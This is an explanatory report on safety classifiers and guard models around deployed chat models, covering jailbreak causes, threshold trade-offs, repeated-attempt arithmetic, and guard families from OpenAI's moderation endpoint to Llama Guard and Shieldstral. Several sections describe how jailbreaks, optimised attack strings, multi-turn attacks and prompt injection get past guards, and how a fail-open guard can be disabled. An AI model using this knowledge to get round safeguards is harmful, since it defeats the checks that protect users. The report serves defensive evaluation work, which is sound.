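# Safety barriers and guard models around deployed AI models: design choices and security value

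## What a safety barrier is and how its value is measured

A safety barrier is the set of classifiers and filters that a company puts around a deployed AI model to catch harmful requests and answers that the model's own training doesn't stop. The protected model is the one that answers the user. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to its input, such as "harmful" or "harmless". In many barriers, the classifier is a guard model, a separate AI model used only to check whether a request or an answer breaks a policy, which is the written list of what the barrier should block and allow. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines a guard model as "a classifier with one job".

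As of late 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run barriers around their strongest public models. How much safety these barriers add depends heavily on what one measures. A barrier that blocks 99% of the harmful requests in a test set may still let a patient attacker through, and it may annoy so many ordinary users that its owner has to loosen it.

### Why training a model to refuse is not enough

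Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the models usually do. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to help anyway. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) traces jailbreaks to two causes in training. The first is competing objectives. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other so that a refusal would be a terrible answer by every standard except safety. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers far fewer cases than the enormous body of text from which the model learns language, so the model can competently handle some requests that resemble nothing in its safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and tests whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed in combination.

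Better training has narrowed the gap. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, but it still fails to refuse about one in twelve. Such scores can also overstate how well a new model resists attack. For the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, while someone targeting Astra would start from attacks that work on it.

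A guard model avoids most of the trouble with competing objectives because it outputs only a verdict, so a refusal doesn't compete with a helpful answer. Some of the trouble remains because many guard models are adapted from chat models and keep some of their tendency to follow instructions. When Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for one family of guards in its comparison, it had to include the order to "never follow instructions inside" the user's message. Guard models also have no special protection against mismatched generalization, since they too learned from a finite set of examples.

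A separate judge also has practical advantages, one being that the developer can replace it without changing the protected model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts the time to make a new classifier in response to a jailbreak at 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of evaluation, though the new version may need days to reach production. An attacker also has to get past both the judge and the protected model. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a jailbreak of a guarded system as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the protected model produces harmful content. The judge adds less security if the same prompts defeat both.

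### One request through the barrier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 behind a set of classifiers that check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check the user's latest message as well as stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

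An input classifier reads only the request. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes the simplest form of the decision. The guard scores the request, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the system returns a fixed refusal message without running the protected model. Otherwise, it forwards the request. Blocking at this point saves the computation needed to write an answer, and the check can often run while the main model starts its work, so it adds little delay for the user.

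Once the request passes, the protected model starts to write. Some barriers add a linear probe at this stage, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. Some arrange their classifiers in a cascade, where the first uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

The answer needs its own check because an innocent-looking request can produce a harmful answer. An output classifier reads only the answer, while an exchange classifier reads it together with the request. Chat products stream, showing words as the model produces them. The system can hold the text back until the check is done, which delays the answer, or it can run the check while the text appears and cut the answer off partway if the classifier flags it. Anthropic's classifiers can cut an answer off partway,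 and Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, tells developers to discard whatever partial answer has arrived, though this can't undo what a user has already read.

Designers decide separately what a barrier does after it flags an exchange. It can block the request or fall back, which means sending the request to a weaker model. In the Claude apps, a flagged Fable 5 request goes by default to one of Anthropic's Opus models, with a visible notice, and the conversation stays on that model unless the user switches back. OpenAI warns that its extra checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop a task. A barrier can also let an exchange through and log it. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline, after the answer has been sent, when no user is waiting and the limits on computing time are looser. With any of these designs, a person may also read flagged exchanges, which is slow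 and expensive.

Anyone testing such a system from outside has to distinguish the barrier's refusals from other refusals and errors, because counting them together measures the whole product and shows little about the barrier. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal comes with its own machine-readable marker, a refusal by the protected model arrives as ordinary text, and a request that fails input validation returns an error code.

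Control over a barrier is shared between the provider, which trains and serves the protected model, and the deployer, which builds a product on it. (One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.) For the built-in barrier, the provider writes the policy, trains the classifiers and sets the thresholds. It also decides on exemptions. Anthropic, for example, manually vets organisations that need a model without real-time blocks on its output. The deployer mostly controls what happens after the barrier flags something. On Anthropic's API, fallback is off until the deployer opts in. The deployer can then accept the route Anthropic recommends for that kind of flag or name up to three models from a permitted list. A deployer can also add its own guard models, choosing their policy and threshold and whether they screen requests, answers or both.

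### Measuring the errors

Attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer. It measures the whole system, including the protected model. Recall and the false positive rate measure the classifier alone. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags.

A guard's recall can be a poor guide to how much it lowers the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues ran nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average with no guard. Checking the requests with Meta's Llama Guard lowered this only to 22.7%, because it missed 70% of the attacks and most of those it caught would have failed anyway. Prompt Guard, a much smaller classifier, missed 60% but lowered the success rate to 16.3%, largely because it caught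 every prompt from one automated method that had succeeded about half the time against the unguarded model. A guard adds security by stopping attacks that the protected model would not have refused. The best guard in the comparison lowered the average to 13.5%, while one defence, which scrambles characters in the prompt, raised it to 30.3%.

A study also has to define what counts as a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as harmful. Judges can mark far too many answers as harmful. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 answers that a standard automated judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm. Attack success rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

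### Moving the threshold

Most guards return a score, and the barrier acts when that score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the guard misses less harm but flags more innocent users. Reducing one error without increasing the other requires a better classifier or better information for it to read.

In practice a developer often starts from the false positives. It picks a budget, say 1%, runs the guard on a collection of harmless prompts, and sets the threshold at the score that 99% of them stay below. Recall is then whatever it turns out to be. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for several detectors that read a model's internals, and measured how many prompts from twelve families of published jailbreaks each one still caught. These are the results for a linear probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

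| Harmless prompts behind the threshold | False positive budget | Actual rate on real users' prompts | Average share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | 5% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Real users' prompts | 5% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Real users' prompts | 1% | 0.4% | 41.6% |

The top row has the highest recall only because it exceeds its 5% limit on flagged prompts. Curated prompts are milder than what people actually type, so a threshold that flags 5% of curated prompts flags more than 10% of real ones. Setting the threshold to flag 5% of real prompts lowers recall by 20 points, and tightening the limit to 1% lowers it by another 27.

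The trade-off between recall and false positives is not always gradual, either. For another detector, on a different model, recall on one family of attacks rose from 11.4% to 100% while the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. At the setting with 11.4% recall, the detector's AUROC on that family was 0.942. AUROC is a common summary score for how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones across all possible thresholds, with 1 as perfect. It can be high even when the deployed guard misses most attacks. These results all come from small open models and attackers who did not try to evade the detectors.

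Providers face the same choice with real customers. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign, and made this "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch. By contrast, Anthropic warned in its 2025 safeguards report that its production classifiers were smaller and had a lower false-positive target than those its outside testers had attacked, so the deployed system might be less robust than the test results implied.

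### When harm is rare

When harmful exchanges are rare, most of a guard's flags can be wrong even if it has high recall and a low false positive rate. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its guard has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The guard flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

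Even a guard that works as intended raises far more false flags than true ones here, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one. The 0.1% false-positive rate is already relatively low. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that rate for Llama Guard 4 on a set of benign prompts, compared with 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation classifier. At 2.2%, with recall still at 95%, the same million exchanges would produce about 22,000 false flags, and fewer than one flag in two hundred would be correct. The rate may be higher still on live traffic, if that traffic differs from the benign test set in the way Tehabsim and colleagues found.

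Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If it moves the user to a slightly weaker model, one harmless exchange in a thousand gets a slightly weaker answer, which most people would tolerate. If it closes an account, ten of every eleven closed accounts belong to innocent users. If it sends the exchange to a human reader, a service with 100 million exchanges a day needs people to read about 110,000 a day. This is why single flags tend to trigger only mild automatic actions, while severe actions tend to require a pattern of flags or a second, more careful check.

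### When attackers try again

Repeated attempts work against the defender. If each harmful attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. By 69 attempts, the attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded. To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, the barrier would have to stop all but about one attempt in 10,000.

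In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests, the defence succeeds against a budget of *n* attempts only if all *n* attacks fail. A single-attempt success rate doesn't show how quickly the defence becomes less likely to hold as the number of attempts grows. The tests cover the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in production.

Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% figure may be too high or too low. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, sending that text a hundred times is no better than sending it once, and 63% may be far too high. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first, so the figure may be too low. Repeated failures also make an attacker easier to detect, because an account with 99 flags is easy to distinguish from an ordinary user's account with one. This helps only if someone keeps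 the logs and acts on them.

### Three different aims

People who argue about whether barriers work often have different jobs in mind.

A modest goal for a safety barrier is to stop casual misuse by people who type a harmful question plainly or paste in a jailbreak from the internet, and who give up after a few refusals. Guards can do this well. In tests by Wang and colleagues, jailbreak prompts from public collections worked 7.8% of the time on a Llama model without a guard. When GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons in writing before its verdict, screened the requests, none of the 1,000 prompts worked. The same guard did not help against an automated attacker that spread its attempt over a conversation and adjusted to the replies. Those attacks succeeded 91% of the time without the guard and 92% with it.

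Determined attackers are harder to hinder, and a barrier's value against them is measured by the hours of skilled work an attack takes and the quality of what the attacker gets. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to hinder such attackers in the area of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It interpreted its own safety standard as requiring "significant obstacles", not safeguards that are 100% effective. It argued that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an isolated leak matters less than a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Even so, Anthropic expected a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on as many as one day in every five to ten. Anthropic also charges for certain requests that its classifiers refuse before any answer appears, including biology requests,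 to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

Anthropic does not claim that its safety barriers make a catastrophic answer practically unobtainable. In 2026 it called making any model fully robust to jailbreaks "probably impossible", and in its 2025 report it conceded that protection is weaker against threats for which a small amount of guidance is enough.

The guard that lets 1% of attempts through shows how much these aims differ. A casual user who tries twice has a 2% chance of success and probably gives up. An attacker who needs thirty separate answers has to make about 3,000 attempts, nearly all of which raise flags, unless they find a universal jailbreak that removes most of that work. But an attacker who needs only one answer to do the damage will more likely than not get it within a hundred attempts.

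## 2022 and 2023: Moderation filters and the first guard models

Safety barriers for language models began as content moderation. On 10 August 2022, OpenAI released its Moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text for developers building products on its models. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented it as a way to make products less likely to produce inappropriate text. Their example customer made AI-driven virtual characters and wanted to keep them appropriate for their audiences.

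### OpenAI's moderation classifier

The same researchers described the classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) as a small GPT model whose output layer they had replaced with eight scoring units, one per category. The categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. All eight describe text that is offensive or disturbing in itself, so calm, accurate instructions for making a weapon don't clearly fit any of them. "I will kill you" counts as violence even when it is a line from a novel.

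Examples to train on were hard to find. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that the team sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so someone labelling random prompts would have to read almost 6,000 to find one such threat. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random batch of real traffic. The team then sent labellers a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They added the new labels to the next version's training data and repeated the process.

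In a test of the method, the team scored 500,000 texts in each round and picked about 2,000 for labelling. At the rates they measured, a random batch of that size contains less than one hateful threat on average, while active learning finds about 13. However, selecting texts with high and middling scores finds only content that the classifier already partly detects. If the classifier confidently scores a harmful text as harmless, as it does with a good jailbreak, that text can reach the labellers only through the random sample.

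The researchers acknowledged that their model was "not strong at handling typos and adversarial inputs". Only about 5% of its training samples were in a language other than English. An early version had also labelled the phrase "black women", on its own, as hateful with high confidence. The researchers used synthetic training examples to reduce this bias but did not eliminate it.

The classifier's developers reported accuracy as AUPRC, a score that summarises the trade-off between recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct), with 1 as perfect. On their own test set, the classifier scored 0.80 for hateful content, against 0.69 for Perspective API, an older filter for online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit. On Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, Perspective scored higher, at 0.98 to the classifier's 0.93. Each filter outscored the other on data that followed its own definitions,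 so a developer's results on its own test set are a poor guide to how its filter will perform on other data.

OpenAI released a successor, omni-moderation, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it also accepts images and improves on the old model in 98% of the 40 languages the company tested. It adds two "illicit" categories for advice on how to commit wrongdoing, which fills part of the gap in the 2022 list. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for the older text-only models. OpenAI still offers omni-moderation in late 2026, and its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains that active learning is still part of how the company builds the training data. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, "not as an automatic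 blocking decision", and when an answer streams, the scores arrive only after the whole text is finished.

### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published an attack that automated jailbreaking. A program searches for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a chat model comply. The strings looked like gibberish, and those found on open models often worked on commercial ones too.

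The gibberish suggested an easy defence. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a prompt X made up of |X| tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), the filter computes

log perplexity(X) = −(1/|X|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

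and blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Ordinary sentences score low and random characters score high. A stricter version cuts the prompt into windows of ten tokens and blocks it if any one window scores too high.

The perplexity filter blocked every gibberish prompt from the published attack, which had worked 79% of the time on Vicuna, a small open model. But perplexity doesn't measure harm. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in their test set, so all of those requests passed by design. A jailbreak in fluent English can pass in the same way. The filter also blocked 6% of harmless prompts on average over five models, and the stricter version blocked 9%, which the team rounded to one in ten and called "untenable". A later survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024),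 credits perplexity filters with a low false positive rate on the grounds that legitimate inputs are rarely improbable, but Jain and colleagues' measurements don't support this.

The team also tried having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the protected model received it, which usually removed the gibberish. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no gibberish attached. On Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the gibberish, it fell only from 96% to 88%. The protected model must still refuse the paraphrased request, so paraphrasing helps little if the model rarely refuses. Paraphrasing also lowered answer quality by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco.

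Splitting words into unusual fragments was a milder way to disrupt the attack strings. On Vicuna, it cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% but raised that of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Wang and colleagues later found that scrambling characters can likewise make a model less safe.

Jain and colleagues then attacked their own defences with full knowledge of how they worked. When the optimiser also had to keep perplexity low, its strings nearly always passed the basic filter but succeeded less often as attacks. The best variant succeeded about half the time without a filter, and only about a third of its prompts passed the stricter one. The paraphraser was less robust, since the team could make one reproduce an attack string intact. They concluded that text optimisers were still weak, and that a defence could be worth having just because it increased the computation an attack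 needed. The original attack already took 513,000 model evaluations. They left open whether better optimisers would end this advantage.

Neither the filter nor paraphrasing lasted as a main defence. The filter only worked against attacks written in gibberish, and attackers could write readable ones instead. Paraphrasing made the product worse for all users. By mid-2024, *SafeAligner* (2024) listed both among the baselines for its new defence.

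### NeMo Guardrails: the deployer writes the rules

Deployers who used OpenAI's endpoint got OpenAI's categories. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and almost any language model, instead lets deployers write their own rails. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) distinguish these "programmable" rails, which the deployer can change while the product is running, from "embedded" rails, which a provider trains into the model.

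The deployer writes these rules as short scripts in Colang, a language that mixes English with Python. When a message arrives, a language model first condenses it into a standard phrase such as "ask about headline numbers", guided by the most similar examples the deployer has supplied. If a script covers that phrase, it determines the next step; otherwise, the model proposes one. The model then writes a reply that fits that step. A company can use these scripts to make its assistant deflect every question about politics, which no general filter for harmful content would do.

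The safety checks were extra steps in the same system. One used a language model to check whether the user's request would make a model break its moderation policies, and another used it to check whether the finished answer was legal, ethical and harmless. This was a general-purpose model that answered yes or no and had no special training for the task.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the checks on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts from Anthropic's public datasets. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 refused only 24% of the harmful prompts by itself, and the two checks together raised the share blocked to 97%. The gain was smaller with gpt-3.5-turbo because it already refused 93%; the checks raised that to about 99%, or roughly six more prompts. They also blocked 5% of helpful prompts with the first model and 2% with the second. Because the prompts came from existing datasets, nobody had adapted them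 to these checks.

The researchers advised deployers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety. It also processed each message in three steps, which took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a normal call.

NVIDIA still develops the toolkit, which now supports specialist judges. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21.0 added an optional engine that checks content safety, topic and jailbreaks in parallel, using the company's own guard models. NVIDIA says that in a later release the engine distinguishes policy violations from crashed checks, and blocks a streamed answer if a check on it crashes. The second version of Colang is still in beta. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo, the better judge of 2023, to be shut down on 23 October 2026.

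### Llama Guard: a language model as classifier

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model trained only to judge whether content is safe. In the *Llama Guard* paper, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that existing moderation services made poor barriers because they used small models, each enforced one fixed policy, and they didn't distinguish users' requests from models' answers. Developers also couldn't retrain these services because they had access only through an API.

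Meta started from Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it as a classifier, meaning that it trained the model further on labelled examples. Llama Guard still takes a prompt and writes text. The prompt contains:

1. the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the AI model's;
2. the policy, as a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what each one forbids and allows;
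3. the conversation;
4. the format of the verdict.

Llama Guard's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate token before writing one, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" works as a score. A deployer can set a threshold on that score, as with any other classifier, and can stop generation after one token if the categories don't matter.

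Llama Guard classifies both requests and answers, with only a change of wording in the task. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI model suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. Llama Guard marks the question as safe and the answer as unsafe, under the category of criminal planning. When it classifies an answer, its input also includes the question, so in this role it is an exchange classifier.

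The training set was small. Meta took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had one of its Llama models write both compliant and refusing answers. Its in-house red team, the staff who test Meta's models by attacking them, then labelled all 13,997 pairs. Three quarters of these went into training, which took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs. In some training examples, Meta deleted the violated category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". The same text could then be unsafe under one policy and safe under another, so the guard model had to use the written policy to label it correctly in both cases.

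That is why a deployer can adapt Llama Guard without retraining it, by putting a different policy in the prompt. Inan and colleagues tested this on two outside datasets as well as their own. The scores are AUPRC:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, requests | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
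| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, from real conversations with AI | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows make Llama Guard look better than it is, because Meta's test set uses Meta's own categories. OpenAI's service had no category for weapons or drugs at the time and scored below 0.1 on both. Some of Meta's categories also have few examples. Only 89 of the 13,997 requests concerned self-harm, which leaves about 22 for the test.

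The third row is more impressive, since Llama Guard nearly matched OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's own data without ever having trained on OpenAI's policy. It scored 0.837 with no adaptation. Describing the new policy added only 0.010, and including two to four examples per category in the prompt added another 0.025, which put it ahead of OpenAI's classifier at 0.872. Most of its success on that test therefore came from the overlap between the two companies' ideas of harm, so the test gives little evidence about how it would perform on a very different policy.

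None of these figures measures resistance to an attacker. Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard might be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in the text it is reviewing. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, most of the jailbreaks got past it.

Meta has since replaced the model but kept the design. Llama Guard 3 checks text in eight languages against 14 hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images. It still returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of categories, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

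### The case for a separate judge

Developers built these systems partly because they believed that a separate classifier is easier to train and update than the model it protects. Rebedea and colleagues pointed out that training a rule into a chat model takes a large set of human ratings, and that users can't easily change the rule afterwards. Training Llama Guard took about 10,500 labelled pairs and a single machine. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 helped it write clearer content policies and build classifiers for new areas faster. The speed of Anthropic's classifier updates in 2025 suggests that the belief in separate classifiers has held up well.

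The other belief, that a judge is free of the pressure to help because it only gives a verdict, was only partly true of the judges of 2023. NeMo Guardrails sent its questions to general-purpose models trained to follow instructions, and Llama Guard also took its policy and task as instructions in a prompt, so these judges could follow the wrong instructions.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* calls checking a model's output "a very strong baseline defense", provided that the checker can recognise harm. But it also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who objected in 2022 that a resourceful attacker should in principle be able to get past any such added layer. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly objects that a verdict is not guaranteed to be reliable if it depends on a language model's understanding of the categories.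 Jain and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2022 implying that a strong detector should be as hard to build as a robust model. Deciding between these views required attacks designed for the particular defence, which *Foundational Challenges* was still calling for researchers to develop in April 2024.

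## 2024 to 2026: Guard models that deployers choose and configure

By the summer of 2026, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, OpenAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI had followed Llama Guard with guard models that anyone could download, so a deployer could build its own barrier around almost any protected model. How well that barrier works depends heavily on the deployer's choices, and the published comparisons are less useful for making those choices than they appear.

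### What the deployer can set

Deployers can use existing software to connect a guard to the model it protects. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*, for example, documents an orchestrator, based on an open-source IBM project, that runs detectors on a model's inputs and outputs.

Wang and colleagues timed the same guard models checking requests and checking answers. Checking answers always took longer, because the guard has to wait for the protected model to finish. Some request checks made the system faster under attack, because the protected model doesn't have to answer blocked requests. Most of the guards added no more than about half a second.

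A guard's language coverage is easy to overlook. The same tests included 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, and the original Llama Guard missed 95% of them. This did little harm because the protected model gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of these prompts even without a guard. The same misses would do more harm with a model that readily answers such prompts.

Deployers can also adjust how strict a guard is without changing a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, has a middle verdict, "controversial", and the deployer decides whether to treat it as harmful.

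The deployer also needs a rule for when the guard gives no verdict because it has crashed, timed out or returned something unreadable. The barrier can either fail open, letting the exchange through, or fail closed, blocking it. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026), a tutorial for Java developers, puts this choice in the configuration alongside the thresholds. Its default timeout is 60 seconds, far too long for a live chat. If a guard fails at random on one message in a thousand, the rule hardly matters, because failing closed blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless messages and failing open lets through about 0.1% of the harmful ones. But if an attacker can provoke the failure, they can disable a barrier that fails open.

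None of these settings affects the barrier that the provider runs. A deployer can't switch off Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's extra checks on GPT-6 Astra, and can't put Anthropic's classifiers around another company's model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 possible guards and left out Anthropic's because the company doesn't offer them separately.

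If a deployer uses a large provider's general-purpose model as its guard, the provider's own filters may block the text the guard is supposed to judge. Waibl and colleagues counted such a block as a verdict of "harmful", and deployers could reasonably do the same.

### The guards on offer

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compares most of the current guard model families, and Artificial Analysis also tested IBM's Granite Guardian. Some families also come in other sizes.

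| Guard | Developer | Parameters | Input | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Text, images | Fixed categories | Label |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion | Text | Fixed categories | Label |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 8 billion | Text | Fixed categories | Label |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 9 billion | Text | Supplied guideline | Score |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 billion | Text | Supplied criteria | Yes or no, optional reasoning |
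| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | Text, images | Built-in or supplied | Label, optional reasoning |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | Text | Supplied | Reasoning, then label |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Text, images | Supplied question | Score |

WildGuard returns separate judgments on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

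OpenAI and Mistral released their guards under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Shieldstral fits in 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, and OpenAI's larger guard, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, according to its model card. OpenAI's smaller guard activates 3.6 billion parameters for each token, slightly more than Shieldstral's 3 billion. It takes longer than Shieldstral mostly because it writes out its reasoning, while Shieldstral writes a single token.

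A deployer that doesn't want to run its own guard model can send text to a hosted filter, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails or Google's Model Armor. This saves hardware and maintenance, but the deployer can't inspect the model or keep using a version the vendor has retired, as users of OpenAI's older moderation models found in 2025.

### Policies supplied at run time

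A guard with fixed categories learns the boundaries of each category during training, which is awkward when deployments need different boundaries. Calvi and colleagues give the example of material that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental health platform. A guard with fixed categories labels it the same way in both places.

Deployers can edit the policy in Llama Guard's prompt, but that doesn't mean the model has learned to follow a new policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and tested the Llama Guard models within a single set of categories. Calvi and colleagues likewise class Llama Guard 4 as non-adaptive.

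In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reasons from whatever policy the deployer provides. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how its software gives the model the written policy as the system message. The model then reasons about the text it is given and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The deployer can change the rules by editing the policy.

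The policy Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests, for example, distinguishes asking for harmful help from mentioning a sensitive topic in news, fiction or education. It then lists nine kinds of violation, classifies everything else as safe, and ends with six labelled examples and the required output format.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model managed this on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. The general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%, and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. The training clearly helps, but both models still got at least one policy wrong on more than half the texts. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, a guard that was right 86% of the time on each would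 get about the same score.

OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of compute. OpenAI has a stronger internal version, which scored 52.2% on the same test, and uses smaller classifiers to select the content that model checks. It sometimes runs the model in the background so the user doesn't have to wait. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches.

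The written reasoning helps a deployer find out why a guard keeps flagging harmless messages, but it isn't always reliable. OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, even language that doesn't match the policy. The guard can also follow the wrong instructions, an old problem with models used as judges. In a chat test where a user's message tried to override the system message, the smaller guard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI did not test this with the model working as a classifier, but the result is still relevant because a guard reads text from people who may be trying to manipulate it.

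Mistral's Shieldstral, released in 2026, uses a supplied policy without any written reasoning. The prompt has three parts: an instruction describing the product and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question, and the text to judge. The model computes a raw score for each of its two possible answers, z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a safety score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score near 1 means that the answer to the question is almost certainly yes. The default threshold is 0.5.

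Such a guard has to learn to answer the specific question it is given, not just detect unpleasant text, so Mistral trained it on contrasting pairs. In one example, the text encourages someone to set fire to a house while people are asleep, and the correct answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence but "no" to one about a neighbouring category. Mistral used 4.4 million samples generated this way, alongside about 50 million from existing datasets.

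On a validation set with unfamiliar categories, a version trained only on public data caught 46% of violations, and 91% of its flags were correct. Adding the generated pairs raised the share caught to 95% but lowered the share of correct flags to 76%. Blending the two versions with a little of the original chat model gave a better balance, catching 86% of violations with 92% of flags correct.

On Mistral's final test of adaptability, Shieldstral had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 94.1%. A guard loses points for flagging a kidnapping when it was asked about physical violence. This is a fair test of whether the guard follows a policy, but the mistake wouldn't matter to a company that wants to block both.

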